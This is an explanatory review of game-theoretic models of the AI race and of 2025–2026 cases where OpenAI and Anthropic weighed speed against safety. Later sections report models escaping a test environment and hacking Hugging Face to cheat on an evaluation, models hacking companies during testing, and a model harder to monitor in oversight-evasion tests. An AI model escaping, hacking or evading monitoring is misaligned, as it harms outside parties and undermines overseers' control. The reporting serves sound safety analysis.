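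Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a starker result. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI, which costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and brings value V to whoever deployed it. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

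The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A player prefers to deploy first whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. If I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the players deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25, although its expected value is positive only above 26.25. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 51.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

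The problem gets worse when a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. The expected loss from catastrophe is then 20 if it deploys and 25 if its rival does. The difference of 5 exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would rush to deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing. This "better us than them" argument grows stronger as the catastrophe gets worse.

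This result depends on Tan's assumption, in the second line, that if a player waits, the rival deploys immediately and its AGI is just as dangerous. If waiting left more time for safety work, or encouraged the rival to wait as well, it would make a catastrophe less likely, and D would again affect the decision. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each side has to take the other's acceleration as given. That may be true of two governments that can't observe each other, but it is less obviously true of companies that watch each other's releases.

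### Pausing when a rival can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than racing. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β.

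When both companies race, their profits grow at rate α − β. When both stay level with the threshold, which the model calls pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two amounts. The hazard in the table is the average danger of racing on from the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1.

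| Hazard of racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not endless racing |

An outcome is stable here if neither company can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. In the middle range, both companies would earn more if both paced, but they may still race because each expects the other to. At a hazard of 0.9, for instance, if a company with a small lead faces a rival that never slows down, it earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, which is enough to keep the race going.

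Danger encourages restraint in this model because a company that pauses can change what its rival does next, unlike in Tan's model, where danger has no effect on the decision to deploy. Faster safety progress also encourages restraint. With g = 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies can keep each other in check at a much lower hazard. Patience helps too, because a patient company gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

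Fudenberg and Koh also find a different effect of information about rivals than Armstrong and colleagues did. They consider companies whose internal models stay hidden until deployment, so a company can stop pacing and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the rival would notice soon enough. The two results are compatible. A team that chooses once can use what it knows about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. If a company can react later, it will also punish a rival it sees speeding up, and the threat of punishment deters the rival.

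AI companies make many decisions over several years, so the second case seems to fit them better. In September 2026, OpenAI kept a stronger model unreleased, an example of the hidden leads that make pacing difficult.

The model includes only two companies, which care only about their own profits and cannot change the speed of safety progress. If they also cared about harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

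### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower three companies would go if they weren't competing. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for making its AI more capable, uses 5% for safety, and serves customers with the rest. If there is no catastrophe, every company ends up with something valuable, and one of them also wins a prize. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

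The common rule in the table sets one research share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

A month of delay gives safety research time to catch up, which lowers the total hazard. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the total by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for the lost time. A racing company delays only if the reduction is at least about 0.083, or 33 times as much. This threshold is higher partly because the company counts only its own share of the hazard it causes. But 0.075 of the 0.083 comes from the contest, because a company that delays alone becomes less likely to win the prize.

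The probability of catastrophe in this race rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four or five. One company can do little alone to reduce it. If one company cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when one company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may speed up if it is small.

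The 18 months are an assumption of the model and not a result. Gan took that figure, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half of their compute into research, and then set the strength of the contest so that they would. The results change considerably with the inputs:

- If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.
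- If racing takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches the period to 84 months.
- If racing takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour.
- If safety knowledge doesn't build up over time, even companies under a common rule have no reason to slow down.

The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Over that period, compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold while the companies did almost no research to improve their models. This is hard to believe, because companies pay for compute with money from customers and investors, who expect better models. The number of months is much less credible than the direction of the result, which is that a common rule would slow three competing companies down by more than any of them would choose alone.

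### People and language models play the game

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. They put participants in pairs, and each one ran a company in a technology race. In every round both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The points earned in a round were:

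| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option.

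A short game between players A and B could go like this:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Progress, A and B | Total points, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 and 1.0 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.0 and 2.5 | 4.4 and 2.6 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 4.0 and 4.0 | 5.0 and 5.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5.0 and 5.0 | 6.0 and 6.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 and 6.0 | 8.4 and 6.6 |

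If the game ends here, A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. The maximum risk of losing everything is 60%, and A chose unsafe in three of the five rounds, so A's risk is 36%. A can therefore expect about 69 points, while B keeps 6.6. If A had chosen safe in round 5, the two would have tied and each could have expected about 43. A's unsafe choice in that round raised A's expected score by 26 points and lowered B's by nearly 37.

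Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose the safe option more often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. At 90%, participants chose the unsafe option more often than not, even though two players who always chose it could expect 6.8 points each from a game of average length, compared with 59 each for two who always chose the safe option.

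The other player's behaviour did predict their choices. The odds that a player would make the unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players whose first choice was unsafe also made more unsafe choices later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The link appears when both players have just chosen safe, and it is barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these cases, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more often people would have chosen safe without one.

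*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models on the same game and on versions for three to five players. Safe development brings little or no profit in the larger games. If five companies all choose safe, each earns 0.8 from the market and pays 1 for safety, so all five lose money every round.

Pham and colleagues checked whether the language models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the score or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Presenting the same game in a different form could also change how they played. The models had no common strategy, and unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players. These results give reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company leaders, and they aren't evidence for or against the theory that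 more competitors make a race less safe.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios called the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Some people object that the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and in many models of the race, it isn't.

The earlier example with invented numbers is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A company whose rival stays out gets −2 by racing and 0 by staying out, so it prefers to stay out too. Small changes to the numbers can produce a different game. If working AGI is worth 50 to the winner instead of 40, a company that races alone gains 5, and the example becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of catastrophe is also much lower, say 5% with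 one company racing and 6% with two, the game becomes what is called deadlock, in which both companies are better off if they both race than if neither does.

The type of game also varies in the experiment. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2.0 each and two safe players earn only 1.0 each, which makes the round a deadlock. Over a whole game, the risk of a setback at the end can reverse that ranking. If players had to make the same choice in every round, a maximum risk between about 13% and 51% would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The three groups were all outside that range. At 10% the players did better by racing together, and at 60% and 90% they faced a coordination game. If players can vary their choices, someone who chooses unsafe once and safe from then on beats an opponent who is always safe, and runs very little risk.

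Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game once the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. So two company leaders can disagree about which game they are playing because they disagree about the expected harm.

The objection affects what would stop a race, but it doesn't show that there won't be one. In a coordination game, companies will slow down if they have good reason to believe that their rivals will. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would break a promise to slow down even if they trusted everyone else to keep it, unless they would be punished for it. In deadlock, they don't want to slow down, so any pressure to do so has to come from outsiders who share the danger.

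### From faster development to wider deployment

Most of these models are about how fast companies develop AI, and much less about how early they release it or how widely people use it.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers. In Tan's model, the players deploy AGI itself, and they do so once. The companies in *To regulate or not* sell products in every round, and the faster ones get more of the market. Near the end of the race, though, that income hardly affects what they do, so they cut corners to win the final prize rather than customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more capable AI brings in higher profits, but the companies don't separately decide how many people should get it.

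In Gan's model, customers compete with research for compute, and serving them adds nothing to a company's payoff. Racing companies leave 45% of their compute for customers, while companies under the common rule leave about 95%. A slower race would therefore free up compute for wider use of existing AI. Gan's model can't show whether this would be good for customers, who would also wait years longer for better AI.

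The race models imply that if a race leads companies to do less safety work, whatever they release will be less safe than it could have been, and wider use will expose more people to the risk. They don't imply that a race leads companies to release AI earlier or to more people, which would happen only if releasing it helped them win.

Releasing an AI model helps a company that needs the revenue or the users to stay ahead. It hurts the company if serving customers takes up chips that researchers need, or if rivals can learn from the released model how far the company has got. None of the race models includes all of these effects, so none can predict whether a race encourages or discourages release on balance.

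## When does expecting AGI soon make companies hold AI back?

A company that expects AGI soon may decide that its chips are worth more in its own research than in serving customers, and it may keep its strongest model for that research instead of releasing it. Its leaders may also withhold a model because they fear what people could do with it or what it might do by itself.

### Customers and researchers need the same chips

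An AI company can use a chip to serve customers, train stronger models or run safety experiments, but only one at a time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from the split in Gan's race model, where racing companies use 45% of their compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Real companies vary a lot around this split. The table combines estimates that Gan collected with figures that Epoch AI, a research group, took from company accounts and press reports.

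| Company and period | Share of compute spending that went to research and development |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, still had little revenue. Anthropic has many customers and published more recent figures in its share prospectus. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Their share seems to be shrinking, but the share spent on research is uncertain because the rest also includes free users and internal use. Anthropic also estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

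Why would a company shift compute away from customers? In Gan's model, compute is best divided when the last unit is worth the same in every use. Suppose that value grows with the square root of compute, so each use has diminishing returns. If x, s and i are the shares for research, safety and customers, and a, b and c measure how much the company values each, it maximises

a√x + b√s + c√i

One more unit of research compute adds a/(2√x), and likewise for the other two. The three are equal when

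x : s : i = a² : b² : c²

Gan derives this rule for a regulator that wants to limit the risk of catastrophe, but the arithmetic also applies to a company pursuing its own interests. Suppose the company starts with Gan's split and then decides that research is worth more because AI can now do much of it.

| How the company values research | Research | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 50% | 5% | 45% |
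| 1.5 times as much | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Twice as much | 80% | 2% | 18% |

Safety research loses compute too, unless the company also comes to value safety more. If the company's total compute doubles in six months, as Gan assumes, customers' share can fall from 45% to 28% and still give them about 23% more compute than before. They would mostly notice that they couldn't buy as much as they wanted.

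Anthropic may have limited customers' use of its models to keep compute for research. The company describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that it values research compute above the revenue the same compute would earn. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic capped customers' use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by doubling its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But Anthropic may have needed the caps because it had bought too few chips. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute.

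Expecting AGI soon doesn't always lead a company to put research ahead of customers. The estimated share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell between 2024 and 2025. A company also needs revenue from customers, and a short timeline makes that need more urgent. But revenue becomes less useful when AGI is very close, because much of a company's compute may have to be bought well in advance. Anthropic, for example, buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts made well before it uses the chips. If AGI is one year away, much of the revenue comes too late, and the chips that earned it might have been more useful in research. Revenue loses its usefulness gradually, since a company can still get some chips quickly if it pays enough. Rijo reported that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter.

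### Keeping the best model for research

A model that can do AI research may be worth more to the company that built it than to any customer. If it speeds up work on the next model, the company gets ahead of its rivals without having to show them what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million over the same period. When chips are scarce, OpenAI gives up some of the revenue it could earn from customers so that its researchers can keep using AI.

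The 3.1 figure counts how long OpenAI's agents ran, not how much they achieved, so *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) overstates it by calling it days of "research output". People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' work. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Still, researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

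The more a model speeds up research, the more a company loses by using its chips for anything else. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its old rate. If that figure reached 5 or 10, customers would have to pay a great deal to compete with the company's own researchers for chips.

So far, the leading companies have mostly used models internally first and then sold them. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest exception. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024 with a plan to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The plan depends on superintelligence arriving soon, because a company without customers can last only as long as its investors will wait. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might change the plan if superintelligence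 turned out to be a long way off. His other reason was that there is value in having powerful AI out in the world where people can see it.

Few companies can do this. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, largely because of its founders' reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more and have promised their investors revenue.

Outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that a company could automate its research with models nobody outside had seen, and then gain capabilities and power too quickly for governments to notice in time. It also warned that a misaligned model could use its position inside the company to influence the training of its successors. At the time, this was mostly a warning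 about the future. OpenAI's figures show that the automation has since become a large part of daily work, although they don't show that anyone has lost control of it.

### Withholding models out of fear

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards and turned out to be fairly harmless. OpenAI's beliefs about future AI still affected the release, which the company had described as an experiment in how to publish AI research, partly because it expected later models to be more dangerous.

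Claude Mythos Preview was a much more serious case. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It didn't offer the model to the public because attackers could have used the same skill to break in. Delay helps here because attackers can't exploit a weakness that has already been fixed. The Next Web points out that Anthropic later released a version of the model four days before filing for its stock market listing. The timing looks awkward, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic released the model because of the listing or because the safeguards had become good enough.

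In June, Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could come within two years and called on the leading companies to slow down or pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive announced some measures of the company's own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he thought companies needed to slow down during "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". The measures affect different stages:

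| Measure | Stage | What Anthropic can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Development | Continue other research and sell its current models |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Release | Train new models and use them internally |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Internal use | Continue that research with older models |

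Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic said it delayed this phase mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment and other safety projects. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

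Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general release to let safety and security catch up with the pace of development. Customers kept the models they already had.

Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model, only eleven days after they were listed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, and delaying a model that doesn't exist yet doesn't reduce current sales. Still, the rise counts against the idea that investors will sell at any sign of caution.

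*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because research continues during the pause, so when the run starts in January, Anthropic can use any better methods its researchers have found since November.

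The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new model until AI could do nearly all white-collar work, but so far the company has promised it only as an experiment. Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for both waits, along with estimates from Gould and Bostock's (2026) *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

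| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These two sets of estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Both depend on the observation that researchers who can't use the newest model will use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the two weeks. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

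The number of days of delay is the right test if the aim is to give society more time. But Anthropic mainly wanted better security and alignment for its next model, and a hundred more people working on safety could help with that even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date. The estimate of two or three days also leaves out any slowdown in capability research caused by moving those people off it. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge yet how much safer the model will be, since training hasn't started.

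Fear of dangerous AI doesn't always lead companies to hold back, even internally. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But Kahn notes that Pachocki also thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. A company that accepted both arguments might release less to the public while speeding up its own research.

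### Why less release is not the same as less risk

Withholding a model protects people from those who would misuse it. A criminal can't use Claude Mythos Preview to break into a hospital's computers without access to it, and stealing the weights is much harder than opening an account. Withholding a model doesn't protect against loss of control in the same way, because the model can escape or do damage from inside the company that built it.

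This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing that same summer, also without the monitoring applied to their public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes these cases and quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Even when a company does publish safety tests, the results may not apply to the version it uses internally if that version has different safeguards.

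Testers sometimes have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because they need to know what it could do without them. But this is dangerous when the model is a capable agent that can reach the internet. Both companies paused some training after the incidents, and Anthropic kept its higher-risk training environments closed for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses addressed the danger more directly than delaying public release would have, because the public didn't have the models.

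Holding back one model also frees chips for others. In August, OpenAI restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but computing power for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction may well have made the work on Astra safer, but it hardly reduced the total computing power used in this training work.

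So the effect on risk depends heavily on how a company uses the compute it takes from customers. Gan's model gives some idea of how much, though it starts from an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe. Moving about ten percentage points of the company's compute from customers to safety research lowers that probability to 58% without delaying any new capability. From there, by Gan's formulas, moving one more point from customers to safety research lowers the probability by about 1.4 percentage points, while moving it to capability research instead raises the probability by about 0.35. Customers give up the same amount of compute either way, though they get better models sooner if it goes to capability research.

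The direction of the second effect depends on how productive safety research is. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, more capability research would slightly reduce the risk, because safety researchers would learn little in the extra time from a slower pace and the company would get through the dangerous period sooner. Gan also argues that a company like Anthropic, which already uses only a small part of its compute to serve paying customers, should take extra compute for safety from capability research rather than from customers.

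Under Anthropic's own measures, the public wouldn't get a new model trained while the pause on general release continues, but the company's researchers could use it after 14 days to build the next one. The people working on a more powerful model would then have the earliest and longest access to the new one.

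## What have AI companies done when speed and safety conflicted?

A company that expects AGI soon has reasons to hurry and reasons to hold back, and it is unclear from theory which are stronger. Since January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to choose between speed and safety several times, usually while their leaders were saying that AGI was close.

### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek, January 2025

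In early January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and a week later the news alarmed American investors. Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that he would move up some of OpenAI's releases (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He added that he looked forward to bringing the world "AGI and beyond".

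It is hard to tell how much effect this had. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on 17 January that the model would come out in about two weeks. He didn't name the releases he was bringing forward. A rival's model changed what he said about the schedule within a week, but that doesn't show that anyone skipped a test, and calling the episode a safety failure goes beyond the evidence.

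On the day Altman responded to DeepSeek, Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced that he had left the company. Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. He argued that even if a lab sincerely wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. Formal models of the race describe the same pressure.

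### Shorter tests and a new clause, April 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had been found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a more capable reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

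Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't have to mean less testing. But automated tests work best for dangers somebody has already thought of. They are less likely to catch the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

Days later, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Under a new clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

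The clause makes some sense for misuse, because a company protects people less by withholding a dangerous ability if criminals can already get it from another company. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second model that nobody can control is an additional danger. The clause also lets one careless company lower the standard at a more careful one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

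Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could be only one or two years away, though it might also take much longer. In February, Anthropic withdrew the promise. It also raised $30 billion from investors that month.

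Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the reason given in Anthropic's new policy, that a pause by one developer while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised a delay under the new version, but only if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

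Whether one company pausing alone makes the world less safe depends on how much more dangerous its rivals are. In Gan's race model, a company that slows down alone makes catastrophe less likely, but all the companies in that model are equally careful. Anthropic's argument holds only if its rivals are considerably more dangerous than it is. Its leaders may well believe this, but they are poorly placed to judge it impartially.

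Anthropic's change also goes further than OpenAI's clause in one respect. OpenAI may relax its rules after a rival has released a risky system, while Anthropic dropped its promise because of what rivals might do during a pause.

Anthropic has nevertheless held back several times since. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Axios at the time of the June release that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". In November it delayed training its next model. None of these decisions shows what Anthropic would do if pausing meant losing the lead.

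### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

The most complete record of a company slowing down and then speeding up again is about GPT-6 Astra. It begins after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules |
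| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did have critical hacking abilities, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying users to follow within days |

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines what OpenAI means by "critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI followed that rule, and Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing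 one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

The framework had not prevented the July incident, though. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below the critical level, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools. OpenAI said it now needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

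OpenAI wrote that its new precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring a model's work added roughly 20% to the computing power the work required. Meanwhile, Fried notes that OpenAI's rivals Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

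OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning about it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company defended the release with its own test results. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

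That is a large improvement, but OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if researchers are less able to see why the model behaved well. Fried reports that the company called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious, but said the model still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

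The version of Astra for ordinary users refused advanced hacking tasks, and OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, also gives a commercial reason for the staged release, which is that it gave OpenAI time to find enough compute for a very large model. She reports that OpenAI submitted Astra to the American government for review. At a briefing, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but declined to explain how the review worked.

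The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. It restarted its large run on 28 August, six days before the first selected organisations could use Astra.

### Pachocki's warning

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay arguing that the whole industry should be prepared to slow down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could lead to recursive self-improvement. He worried that nobody was ready for the consequences.

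Pachocki's worry comes from how companies train AI systems. Researchers repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of compute, and the resulting model is too complex for them to understand fully. Yet they have to make it behave well in situations that its training never covered. Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do the task it has been given, and value alignment, which is whether it follows good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

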